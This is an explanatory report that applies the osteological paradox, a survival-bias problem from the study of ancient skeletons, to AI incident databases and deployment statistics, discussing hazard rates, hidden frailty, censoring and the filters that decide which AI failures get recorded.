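# Selective survival and hidden heterogeneity in AI incident records and deployment safety statistics

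## What do AI incident records contain, and why compare them with skeletons?

An AI incident record is a list of failures or harms involving AI systems. Regulators and the companies that operate the systems keep such lists, and others are in public databases. Journalists and policymakers use them to judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Others measure how often the systems now in use go wrong. Both approaches miss some deployed systems, because incident databases cover systems that failed, usually conspicuously, and statistics from current use cover systems that have lasted long enough to be counted.

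Researchers who study past populations through skeletons face a similar problem. At any given age, they see only the people who died, who were on average less healthy than those who survived. James Wood and colleagues called this the osteological paradox in 1992 and argued that it can make the skeletons of a healthier population look sicker.

### Databases, regulators' files and operators' figures

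The AI Incident Database (AIID) is one of two large public lists of AI incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), Sean McGregor recalls starting the work behind it in late 2018 and modeling it on aviation, an industry that archives its accidents and learns from them. The database's editors define an incident as any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system, so the database includes unproven accusations. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an example of a near harm.

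*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that editors added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. Of these, 27 concern scams and impersonation, 25 political influence operations, 19 fabricated citations and similar errors in formal documents, and 18 robotaxis, delivery robots and other systems in the physical world. Atherton warns that these groups partly reflect what the editors happened to research, so they do not measure how often each harm occurs. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* advises treating the database as representative of "public incidents" only.

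The other large list is the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software to assemble it from news coverage and calls it an "automated media discourse monitor". AIM separates incidents, in which harm has happened, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. Among its entries for 1 December 2026, a lawsuit by American parents over Google's Gemini in schools counts as an incident, and a warning from Denmark's central bank about AI-driven cyberattacks counts as a hazard. (A hazard in this sense is an event. The hazard rate, defined below, is a number and a different thing.)

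*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 incidents, and AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Both have grown since. In September the highest-numbered entry on the AIID's home page was Incident 1681, which is a serial number, not a total. In early December AIM's page showed only a combined total of about 19,533 incidents and hazards. AIM is larger partly because it contains many more duplicates, as well as general articles about a type of harm.

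Entries also differ in how much harm they cover. Incident 1585 in the AIID covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake. Incidents 1567 and 1568 each cover one delivery robot that crashed into a Chicago bus shelter. The crashes happened two days apart and involved robots from different companies. Paeth and colleagues describe the same problem with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as one for each family.

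Smaller databases cover narrower subjects. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes 487 records, mostly about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. The registry samples public disclosures, so the total number of agent runs from which these records came is unknown. The agent's access to tools is also unknown in all 487 records.

Regulators can require companies to report incidents, while public databases have to find them in the news. California requires every company that tests automated cars on public roads to report its collisions, and it also has records of the miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) could therefore use the state's records as a benchmark for the AIID's media-based entries on automated cars. Few other AI systems are subject to such a requirement. The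 EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, cover only the most serious incidents, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither law requires the authorities to make the reports public.

The companies that run AI systems are best placed to count failures, but they seldom share their counts because, as McGregor explains, a written account of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. In October 2025, however, OpenAI reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which indicates how often a failure could occur. It also compared how often several of its models did fail, by giving undesired replies in difficult conversations of this kind.

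At a much smaller scale, *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports eight weeks of silent failures in a single agent system with about 40 jobs. Although the operators wrote the log themselves and had full access to the system, it includes only the failures that were eventually detected.

### From counts to hazard rates

Suppose that a record contains 12 failures. (The number is invented, as are the others in this example.) Whether 12 is many depends on the exposure, meaning the amount of use during which a failure could have occurred. One can count exposure in miles, conversations or patients. For a mixed collection of AI systems a convenient unit is the deployment-month, where a deployment is one AI system in use by one operator for one purpose. If the deployments behind the record ran for 4,000 deployment-months in all, the rate is

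12 / 4,000 = 0.003 failures per deployment-month,

or about one failure in every 333 months of use. Four hundred deployments running for ten months give this exposure, and so do 4,000 deployments running for one.

Most incident records include the numerator (the 12) but not the denominator (the 4,000). *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that exposure is rarely recorded, "so counts are not rates". It uses incident narratives without denominators to classify causes and reports no rates from them. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) identifies operators' own audit data as the most direct source of the missing exposure figures.

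Looking at the failure rate instead of the count can reverse a conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations with chatbots involved a US user seeking support over self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. Between 2024 and 2025, these failures rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, which on its own would suggest that chatbots were getting worse. But the total number of such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. These numbers are rough, since they extend OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbots, and the study reports medium confidence in them.

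A rate of this sort still lumps a deployment's first month together with its fortieth. The hazard rate separates them. It is the rate of failure at a given moment among the units still at risk at that moment. If T is the time at which a unit fails, the hazard rate at time t is

h(t) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t) / Δ, as Δ shrinks to zero.

The condition after the bar, T ≥ t, excludes units that have already failed. In another invented example, 1,000 deployments start on the same day, and we follow each one to its first serious failure. In the first month 50 fail, so the hazard rate is 50 / 1,000 = 0.05 per month. That leaves 950 in the population at risk, which is all the units that could fail in the period, whether or not they do. In the second month 19 of the 950 fail, so the hazard rate is 19 / 950 = 0.02 per month.

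The 1,000 deployments will differ in how likely they are to fail, for example because one operator checks every output while another checks none. Demographers use "frailty" to mean a unit's lasting tendency to fail, relative to the average of its group. The usual model treats frailty as a multiplier z, so a unit's hazard rate is z × h₀(t), where h₀(t) is the hazard rate of a unit with average frailty. A deployment with z = 2 is twice as likely to fail in the next short interval as an average deployment of the same age, and one with z = 0.5 is half as likely. If the recorded data do not show these differences, the population has hidden heterogeneity.

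Now suppose the observer stops after the second month. Of the 1,000 deployments, 931 have not failed, and the observer knows only that each has lasted more than two months. These cases are censored, meaning that observation ended before any failure occurred. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), a proposal for predicting when AI agents will break down, stresses that an analyst must keep such cases. Someone who looked only at the 69 failures would conclude that no deployment survives its second month. Censoring distorts the results more when the reason for stopping is itself linked to risk, for instance when an operator retires a system because it has begun to misbehave. Statisticians call this informative censoring.

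Left truncation leaves out deployments that ended before the records began. If the operators shut down the 69 systems that failed, and a regulator opens a register of AI deployments at the start of the third month, the register will list only the 931 still running. A censored deployment appears in the data with an incomplete history, but the 69 are missing from the register, and nothing in it indicates that they existed.

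### A cemetery and a survey of the living

An incident database resembles a cemetery because cases enter it when they fail, while deployment statistics resemble a survey of the living because they cover systems that are still deployed. This comparison is this report's own inference, and literature searches found no published work that applies the osteological paradox to AI records.

Other researchers have compared AI incidents with disease. Abraham and colleagues treat incident reports as a public-health agency treats reports of disease, correcting them for delay, media attention and exposure, and Mengesha and colleagues liken AI systems to pathogens moving through populations of unknown size. Those analogies concern how many events occur and how many are recorded. The skeleton problem also concerns which units are left to have events at all. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) is mathematically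 closer because it draws on the demographers' papers about frailty, but it deals with failures during a task, not with systems dropping out of use over months or years.

If the comparison holds, incident records and surveys of running deployments should be biased in opposite directions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 deployments are fragile and 80 are robust. Within a year, 15 of the fragile ones and 8 of the robust ones fail, and their operators shut them down. The incident record then holds 23 systems, of which 15 (65%) were fragile, while a survey of running deployments covers 77, of which 5 (6%) are fragile. The true share at launch was 20%, so a reader would overestimate it about threefold by treating the failures as typical and underestimate it by about the same factor by treating the survivors as typical. More data of the same kind would not correct either estimate,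 because a million deployments with the same mix and failure rates would give the same percentages.

Anyone with both files for the same 100 deployments could add them together and recover the 20%. AI records seldom allow this. Mengesha and colleagues observe that, for most types of AI harm, data on deployment and use do not exist or are not public. Incident databases and operators' statistics also rarely describe the same set of systems. California's file on automated cars is unusual because it includes both collisions and miles, more like a burial register kept next to a census.

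The direction of the error also depends on the question. The 65% and the 6% are errors about what kinds of systems exist. An incident database usually undercounts failures because so many never reach it, so Mengesha and colleagues use its counts as a lower bound on harm.

The analogy fits some entries badly. Scams, influence operations and synthetic sexual imagery account for 64 of the 148 entries the AIID added for May to July 2026. In many of these, a person used an image or voice generator to deceive or abuse somebody. The generator did what its user wanted, so it would be odd to say that it died or even broke down. The analogy fits malfunctions better, such as a robot failing to detect a glass bus shelter.

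A person who dies leaves the living population and enters the cemetery at the same time, but an AI system can fail many times and remain in use. Atherton's list for those three months has at least six entries for Waymo robotaxis, from a collision with a cyclist in February 2025 to a car that caught fire after driving over a firework in July 2026, and Waymo's cars kept running in between. An operator can also retire a system whose faults never made the news, and that system then disappears from the deployment statistics without appearing in an incident database.

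*A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) notes that reliability models built around a single failure do not directly apply to systems whose errors recur. Using survival analysis on AI systems first requires choosing an event to stand for death, such as the first serious failure or withdrawal from use. Withdrawal is the closer match because it removes the system from the population at risk, while a failure resembles a death mainly in adding an entry to the record.

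## How can a healthier population leave sicker-looking skeletons?

In *The Osteological Paradox*, a 1992 article in *Current Anthropology*, the anthropologists James Wood, George Milner, Henry Harpending and Kenneth Weiss argued that the two usual ways of judging a past population's health from its cemetery could both give the wrong answer, sometimes the opposite of the right one. Their argument applies even though archaeologists do not have to choose an event to stand for death, since each person dies once and the cemetery holds whatever remains of the body.

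Researchers counted lesions, the marks that disease or hunger leaves on bones and teeth, and inferred that populations with more lesions were sicker. They also inferred that people had lived shorter lives in populations with a lower average age at death. Wood and colleagues raised three problems with these inferences. Populations grow and shrink, which changes the ages of the dead (non-stationarity). The people who die at a given age are frailer than those who live past it (selective mortality). People also differ in frailty in ways that are not visible in their bones (hidden heterogeneity).

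### Why ages at death depend on births

A stationary population has no migration, constant birth and death rates at every age, and as many births as deaths. In such a population the average age at death equals life expectancy at birth, which is how long newborns would live on average under the current death rates. In a growing population the average age at death is lower than life expectancy. The old people who die this year were born when there were fewer births, while the infants who die come from a much larger generation. Children therefore make up a larger share of the burials, even if no child's chance of dying has changed.

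An invented village shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 40% of newborns die at age 2 and the other 60% at age 60, so that life expectancy is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 60 = 36.8 years. If births grow by 3% a year, then for every 1,000 babies born two years ago, only 180 were born sixty years ago. This year the village buries 400 two-year-olds and 108 sixty-year-olds, whose average age at death is

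(400 × 2 + 108 × 60) / 508 ≈ 14 years.

An archaeologist who used this average as life expectancy would be wrong by more than 22 years. More generally, if f(a) is the share of newborns who die at age a, and r is the yearly growth rate, the number of deaths at age a is proportional to f(a) / (1 + r)^a. Growth discounts deaths at older ages just as an interest rate discounts later payments.

Wood and colleagues point out that small changes in fertility greatly alter the ages at death in a cemetery, while even quite large changes in mortality hardly alter them. A low average age at death is therefore better evidence of many births than of short lives. This argument does not depend on differences in frailty, since the invented villagers all face the same risks from birth.

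Wood and colleagues applied the point to Dickson Mounds, a prehistoric burial site in Illinois whose people came to depend on maize. Earlier researchers had found that people there with tooth enamel defects died younger on average than those without. Illness or hunger in childhood can interrupt enamel growth, and the researchers concluded that the same stress had permanently weakened the children who survived it. Wood and colleagues used a two-group model to show that the skeletons also fit a very different history.

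| | Healthier group | Less healthy group |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 37 years | 30 years |
| Average age at death in the cemetery | 15 years | 32 years |
| Share of the enamel defects | all | none |

The averages reverse because the healthier group has more children, and all the defects occur in that group. A defect can form only if the child survives long enough for the enamel to keep growing, so a group whose children survive illness can have more defects than a group whose children die of it. Someone who compared the two sets of skeletons would conclude that defects are associated with lives 17 years shorter, even though people in the group with defects could expect to live seven years longer.

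The model shows that this history is possible, but its numbers are extreme. With the invented death rates above, an average age at death of 15 requires growth of almost 3% a year. Such a group doubles about every 24 years, and within a century it would outnumber a neighbour of constant size by about seventeen to one. If the two groups shared a village, almost all the burials would eventually come from the growing group. A smaller difference in fertility would cause less distortion, but it could still hide or reverse a modest difference in life expectancy.

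### Who dies, and who lives long enough to be marked

Selective mortality makes cemeteries hard to compare because the gap in health between the dead and the living of the same age varies. Wood and colleagues showed this with an example about children's heights. Short children are more likely to die than tall ones, and the living children of a certain age average 100 cm in two populations. The children who die average 95.7 cm in the population with low mortality and 98.6 cm in the one with high mortality. When few children die, most of the deaths are among the shortest. As mortality rises, the deaths include more children of ordinary height, so the average height of the dead moves closer to that of the living and would reach 100 cm if every child died.

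Living children were equally tall in both populations, but more of them died in one. An archaeologist who measured the skeletons would see taller children in the population with higher mortality and might well conclude that they had eaten better.

In another example, Wood and colleagues imagined three groups, one under no stress from disease, one under moderate stress and one under heavy stress. People in the unstressed group develop no bone lesions because they are not ill. Under moderate stress, many people fall ill and live long enough for lesions to form. Under heavy stress, the disease kills people before lesions can form. The skeletons of the healthiest and sickest groups therefore look alike, and those of the moderately stressed group look worse than either.

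So the number of lesions first rises and then falls as conditions get worse. A population that moves from heavy to moderate stress will leave more lesions, although its health has improved, while one that moves from moderate stress to none will leave fewer. A change in the number of lesions is therefore not enough to tell whether health improved or worsened. Ages at death might help, because heavily stressed people die young, but a high birth rate also raises the share of young people in a cemetery. The flaws in each of these two usual measures make it harder to correct the other.

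Hidden heterogeneity prevents researchers from sorting this out skeleton by skeleton. Frailty leaves no mark of its own on bone, so they can't compare frail people with frail people and sturdy with sturdy. McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Optimism to Opportunity* that a skeleton without lesions may belong to someone who was too frail to survive the disease, someone who resisted it, or someone who never encountered it. Wood and colleagues also fitted mortality curves to a real cemetery to show that the death rate of a mixed population can follow a path that no individual's risk of death follows.

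### Healed and active lesions

Some lesions can be classified as active, meaning the bone was still reacting when the person died, or healed, meaning the bone had already begun to repair itself. Wood and colleagues made this distinction with skeletons from an Oneota cemetery, which Native American villagers used in Illinois around 1300. People with active lesions died while they were ill, possibly of that illness, whereas people with healed lesions had survived it. Counting all lesions as signs of poor health therefore groups people who had recovered with people who were still sick.

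Later work on other cemeteries supports the distinction. McFadden and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Sharon DeWitte of medieval Londoners whose bones had grown a new outer layer in response to disease. Those with active lesions of this kind tended to die younger than their peers, and those with healed ones tended to die older. A study of porous skull lesions likewise found that people with active lesions had a higher risk of death than those with healed lesions or none.

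In *A paleoepidemiological approach to the osteological paradox* (2020), McFadden and Oxenham tested how far one common lesion, cribra orbitalia, misleads researchers who ignore this. Cribra orbitalia is a patch of small holes in the roof of the eye socket. Researchers have found active lesions only in children and adolescents, so adults with the lesion survived whatever caused it. McFadden and Oxenham compared the ages at death of people with and without the lesion in 52 skeletal samples from Europe and the Americas, then repeated the comparison without anyone who had died before age 15.

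With everyone included, people with the lesion died significantly younger in 37 samples. Without the children, the link disappeared or reversed in 21 samples and remained in 16. In those 21, the lesion had seemed to shorten adult lives largely because so many of the people with it had died as children. Removing the children also makes each sample smaller, so in some of the 21 a real but weak link may have dropped below statistical significance. The records did not distinguish active from healed lesions, and McFadden and Oxenham could use age only as a rough substitute. Still, the 16 samples in which the link remained suggest that childhood illness left people frailer in some places, while the other samples show no such sign.

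Researchers can also look for the same lesions in living people. *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* (Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues, 2025) reports on CT scans of 375 Tsimane adults, nearly all aged 40 or over. The Tsimane live mainly by farming, fishing and hunting in the Bolivian Amazon, and their death rates resemble those of Europe in the 1800s. The scans showed eye-socket lesions in 23 people, or 6%. These people had fewer of certain immune cells and a higher risk of tuberculosis, but they were no more likely to have other respiratory infections. They were also no more likely to be anaemic, although archaeologists had often attributed the lesions to anaemia.

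The result somewhat supports reading this lesion as a sign of lasting weakness, at least in one population. But a survey of people over 40 has its own selection problem, because it leaves out everyone whose childhood illness killed them earlier. Among the Tsimane in the study, the odds of having the lesion fell by about 7% with each year of age. This could happen because people with lesions die sooner, or because the lesions slowly heal until the holes are no longer visible. Anderson and colleagues note that nobody knows how fast the lesions heal.

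Anderson and colleagues also point out that selection affects the young dead most. Children who died may have been very unlike those who survived. The old in a cemetery resemble their living peers more closely, because a large share of those peers also die soon. The dead represent a group better when more of its members die, as was also true of the children's heights.

### Did farming make people sicker?

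The best-known dispute over the paradox concerns the change from foraging to farming, which began in the Middle East more than 10,000 years ago and happened independently in several other places. *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, a collection of regional studies edited by Mark Cohen and George Armelagos in 1984, became the standard case that health declined with the change. Early farmers' skeletons usually have more signs of infection, more porous skull lesions and more enamel defects than those of the foragers before them, and their average age at death was often lower.

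They also tended to be shorter. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (2020) cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses of populations from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. It also notes exceptions, including places where height stayed the same or increased.

Wood and colleagues argued that the skeletons were as consistent with better health as with worse, though they did not claim that farming had improved health. If farmers ate more reliably, more of them would have survived illnesses that killed foragers, and the survivors would have carried the lesions. If farmers had more children, their cemeteries would contain younger people. And if short children died less often than before, the cemeteries would contain more short adults.

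Harpending had already pointed to a similar pattern in a living population, the !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari. Children of !Kung families who had settled down often looked less healthy than the children of those who still foraged, but they were more likely to survive.

Cohen replied several times, most fully in *Does Paleopathology Measure Community Health?* (1997). He accepted that the frequency of a lesion in a cemetery is not its frequency among the living, and that a rising birth rate can lower the average age at death. His main argument was that other evidence supports the view that health declined with farming. Studies indicate that early cereal farming yielded less food for the same work than hunting large animals, so people probably took it up out of necessity. Epidemiology also suggests that permanent settlements had more disease, because hookworm and other parasites spread easily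 there and larger groups can sustain infections such as tuberculosis. Cohen considered the !Kung a poor guide to ancient foragers because cattle ranches had taken much of their best land, and he preferred the Hadza of Tanzania.

This is the right kind of reply because its evidence on hookworm and hunting returns doesn't come from cemeteries, so selective mortality there cannot distort it. The evidence is strongest on exposure to disease, which very probably rose when people settled, and weaker on survival. People who eat more regularly can catch more infections and still die less often, and that combination would leave more lesions. The choice of comparison also matters a good deal. Cohen and Harpending both used living foragers but reached opposite conclusions, partly because they chose different groups.

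Cohen also argued that many separate comparisons should outweigh the errors in any one of them. Even if selective mortality distorts the evidence from each cemetery, he reasoned, the dead should be roughly proportional to the living, and the general trend should emerge across many sites. Averaging would remove errors that vary randomly from site to site, but not an error caused by farming itself. If farming raised fertility or reduced child mortality in most regions, it would bias the skeletal evidence in the same direction in most regions, and adding more sites would not correct that bias.

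Cohen also objected that higher fertility would visibly lower the average age at death only if growth had accelerated five to ten times as much as the archaeologist Fekri Hassan had estimated for the period after farming began. In the invented village above, growth of 0.1% a year lowers the average age at death only from 36.8 to 36.0, a difference no archaeologist could detect. Growth of 1% lowers it to 28.5, and growth of 2% to 20.7. Cohen is therefore right if farming populations grew slowly and steadily.

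Later research suggests that they often did not. According to *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans*, the leading theory of the period is that early farming populations at first grew by 1% to 2% a year because women had more children. Mortality then rose, especially among infants, until growth stopped. Some of the evidence comes from counts of radiocarbon dates, which indicate how much people left behind in each period and do not depend on the ages of skeletons.

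Living people provide a smaller piece of evidence for the rise in births. *Demography of grandmothering* (2025) reports that among the Agta of the Philippines, settled mothers, who farm more, have about 7.7 children at current rates, compared with 6.6 for mobile mothers, who forage more.

Wood and colleagues' explanation of ages at death is thus plausible for a cemetery used during the boom. Cohen's reading is more plausible for one used in the centuries afterward, when mortality had caught up. If a cemetery spans both periods, archaeologists often cannot date individual graves closely enough to tell which period they belong to.

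Differences in height are harder to explain by selection. Cohen objected that selection could explain why farmers were shorter only if short people accounted for a significant part of all deaths, and that the argument does not work between populations whose living members already differed in height. A rough calculation supports him on the size of the effect. It uses Wood and colleagues' average heights for the children who died, and assumes that 10% of children die where mortality is low and 50% where it is high (these shares are invented). The survivors then average 100.5 cm and 101.4 cm respectively, so lowering mortality from 50% to 10% would make the survivors only about 1 cm shorter on average. Selection of this strength could explain only a small decline in height.

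Even a real decline in height doesn't necessarily mean that people ate worse. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023), a study of the central Mediterranean, suggests that early farmers' bodies may have diverted energy from growth to fighting infection or having children sooner. The infection explanation supports Cohen's argument, while earlier childbearing is compatible with a well-fed population that had many children.

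The lesions and ages at death that started the dispute do little to settle it. Evidence from outside the cemetery makes it likely that farmers met more infectious disease than foragers did, and the fact that their bodies became smaller in so many places suggests some harm during childhood. Whether they also died younger remains uncertain.

### Thirty years of responses

Alan Goodman, who had studied the Dickson Mounds skeletons, objected in 1993 that Wood and colleagues had attacked a "stale characterization" of the field. McFadden and Oxenham summarise him as arguing that researchers could overcome the paradox by combining several kinds of evidence about illness and age. Many researchers, however, have continued to work much as before.

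*The Osteological Paradox* has more than 2,500 citations. McFadden and colleagues reviewed the responses to it in 2026, following a workshop of archaeologists and philosophers. According to their review, the most common response is a "tip of the hat", in which a paper mentions the paradox as a limitation and then interprets lesions in the traditional way. Some papers raise the paradox only to explain away a surprising result, and it appears much less often when results are as expected. A researcher who doubts only unwelcome results will end up with findings that look more consistent than the evidence is.

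The review cites an earlier survey of the field, *Twenty-First Century Bioarchaeology* (2022) by Jane Buikstra and colleagues, for the claim that this response is the most common. McFadden and colleagues chose not to name individual papers that respond this way.

The children's heights show that a comparison between two populations can fail even when the living populations are identical. This is a problem for other researchers who have given up claims about how healthy a population was and only make relative claims, such as "this village had more lesions than that one", which seem safer. McFadden and colleagues also object that relative claims are unstable too without a model of how the groups differ in unseen ways.

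Researchers can instead reconstruct one person's life in detail from the skeleton's injuries, diseases and surroundings. This avoids estimating how common an illness was, but the problem returns when the researcher describes the person as sicker or healthier than the rest of the community.

A few researchers refuse to draw any conclusion about health. McFadden and colleagues respect the caution but object that it adds no knowledge. Refusing is reasonable when a cemetery is the only evidence, but less so when a researcher could check the lesions against living patients, or the ages at death against independent evidence of population growth.

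The more ambitious responses use models to estimate how a lesion relates to the risk of death at each age, or to simulate whole populations and find out which histories would leave the same cemetery. This work also showed that adding up signs of poor health can mislead. An early score counted up to 13 signs in each skeleton, on the assumption that a higher total meant greater frailty, but later analysis found that adults with the highest and lowest scores both had a raised risk of death. Some people had few signs because they were healthy, and others because they had died before signs could form, as in the heavily stressed group that Wood and colleagues imagined. A newer method first tests which signs go with early death in a particular cemetery and includes only those, which makes scores from different cemeteries hard to compare.

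McFadden and colleagues also treat the paradox as an example of what philosophers call underdetermination, when the available evidence fits two or more incompatible theories. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, several theories of how the virus spread fitted the evidence, but new data soon eliminated some of them. In cosmology, some questions about the shape of space and time may stay open for good, because no one can observe enough of the universe. The review considers the skeletal paradox closer to the virus case, since researchers can still obtain ancient DNA, run experiments and study living people. This optimism seems justified for questions that such evidence can help answer, but digging up more skeletons of the same kind would not help without it.

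### The conditions that produce the paradox

The argument can apply to any record of units that die, fail or drop out, if the following conditions hold.

1. Units enter the record when they fail, and researchers lack a matching record of the population at risk.
2. Units differ in frailty, frailer units tend to fail sooner, and the data do not identify which units are frail.
3. The groups under comparison differ in how large a share of their units fail, in how fast they are growing, or both.
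4. The sign that researchers use to judge health depends on survival, because it takes time to appear or because a unit has to withstand some damage in order to show it.

Some distortions can arise without all four conditions. Growth can lower the average age at failure even if all units are equally frail, as in the invented village. The children's heights example needs differences in frailty and in mortality, but height is not a mark that only survivors acquire. The example of the three stressed groups relies on the last condition, since heavy stress leaves no lesions only because it kills people before lesions form.

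These conditions can distort a comparison without reversing it. Suppose that two populations, A and B, have averages L_A and L_B among the living and D_A and D_B among the dead, for height or any other measure. Write b for the bias in each population, which is the average of the dead minus the average of the living. Then

D_A − D_B = (L_A − L_B) + (b_A − b_B).

If the bias is the same in both populations, the last term is zero and comparing the dead gives the right answer, however large the bias is. The comparison reverses only if the difference in bias is larger than the true difference and has the opposite sign. In Wood and colleagues' example, the bias in height is −4.3 cm where mortality is low and −1.4 cm where it is high, a difference of 2.9 cm. If those biases stayed the same, children in the low-mortality population could be taller in life by any amount less than 2.9 cm and their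 dead would still be shorter. If they were 4 cm taller in life, their dead would be only 1.1 cm taller.

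## Which AI failures get recorded, and which leave no trace?

An AI failure can leave no trace. Someone has to notice it, connect it to AI and make it public before a database can list it. Mengesha and colleagues describe this process as a funnel with six filters, and a failure that stops at any of them never becomes an entry. A failure's inclusion probability is its chance of passing all six.

AI incident records reflect two rounds of selection. Frail systems are more likely to fail, and some failures are much more likely than others to reach a database. The second round can distort the record even if all systems are equally frail.

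### Six filters between a failure and a database

Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The process of reporting such a failure could stop at any point before it is recorded.

Someone has to notice a harm before it can be recorded. When a robotaxi hits a cyclist, everyone at the scene knows. But an applicant turned down by a biased screening system sees only their own rejection, and the pattern appears only if someone compares thousands of applications.

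Attribution requires someone to recognise that AI caused the harm. Rejected loan applicants may blame their income or a bank clerk. Paeth and colleagues point out that blaming an AI system means claiming that the harm would not have happened without it, which sometimes nobody can verify.

An AI failure enters the record only if someone documents the harm and the document survives. A company's logs may omit the system's inputs and outputs, and someone may corrupt or destroy the logs. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps even where the law requires reporting.

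A failure is disclosed only if the record of it reaches someone who will report it. The lender has the data but little reason to publicise it. Users can also have reasons to stay silent. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, suggest that forbidden use of generative AI at school and work may be common but seldom reported, because people hide it.

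Capture requires a database to pick up the report. An article in a small local newspaper may escape editors who read mostly English-language news.

To be in scope, a report must fit the database's definition of an incident. By 2022 the AI Incident Database (AIID) had a backlog of reports that did not. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of research showing that small changes to street signs can fool machine-learning software. This was not an incident because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. The database now lists such reports separately, as "issues".

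In Mengesha and colleagues' example, no victim can afford to sue, no journalist covers the story, and the lender replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

They say the biases at the different filters multiply, but they do not put numbers on them. The numbers in this table are invented. The acute case could be a chatbot's shocking reply to an American user, which spreads on social media, and the diffuse case the credit-scoring model.

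| Filter | Acute case | Diffuse case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Attribution | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Recording | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Capture | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Scope | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| **All six** | **31%** | **0.13%** |

Each number is the share of cases that pass a filter, out of those that passed the filters above it. The inclusion probability is the product of the six:

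0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.31

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.0013

The acute failure is about 240 times more likely to enter the database than the diffuse one. If 1,000 failures of each kind happened, the database would contain about 307 acute failures and one diffuse failure. No single filter explains the gap, since the largest difference, in attribution, is only 4.5-fold.

For the same reason, fixing one or two filters would not close the gap. If a law made companies report every failure in their own records, disclosure and capture would rise to 1 in both columns. The acute case would then have a 73% chance of inclusion and the diffuse case 2.1%. The gap would still be about 35-fold, because a lender cannot report a pattern it has not noticed.

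Many failures fall between these extremes. Mengesha and colleagues place algorithmic bias discovered through lawsuits there, along with incidents that academics find in surveys before journalists do.

### How the two largest databases find their cases

People submit reports to the AIID, and human editors review them. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors submit an article they happened to be reading, though some set up keyword alerts or run searches.

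Four people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene (2025) in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. Seven submitter names covered more than 70%, although one was "Anonymous", which may stand for many people. The newspapers and magazines that supplied the most reports were American or British, with *The Guardian* first.

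The database's contents thus depend on what a few people read and how much time they have. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. They note that a small team of the database's editors submitted many of the reports on police use of AI, so the topic's prominence may partly reflect the team's interests.

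Richards and colleagues decided against using the number of reports on an incident, which ranges from 1 to 58, as a measure of public attention, because one prolific submitter told them that searches for more articles usually ended when new ones stopped adding anything or time ran out. *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*, an early post from the AI Incident Database, acknowledges that the database is missing many incidents that meet its criteria.

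The OECD's monitor, AIM, uses software instead of volunteers to find incidents in the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. This method covers far more news than volunteers could read, but it introduces other errors.

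The software processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so later coverage of an event can become a new entry. If a robotaxi injures a pedestrian, the police publish their findings ten days later, and the victim sues the following year, AIM could list three incidents. Mengesha and colleagues think the window has a real effect on AIM's counts, because news about an incident often continues for months or years.

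AIM's duplicates and general articles inflate its counts further. Mengesha and colleagues searched its 2025 entries for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches. Removing the duplicates and general articles left three individual cases.

AIM's window can count one event as several, but the AIID can undercount failures because one entry can cover thousands of cases. Its editors expected popular systems to repeat their failures very often, so they introduced the "variant", a failure with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known incident. When an editor groups variants under one heading, a frequent failure looks like a single event.

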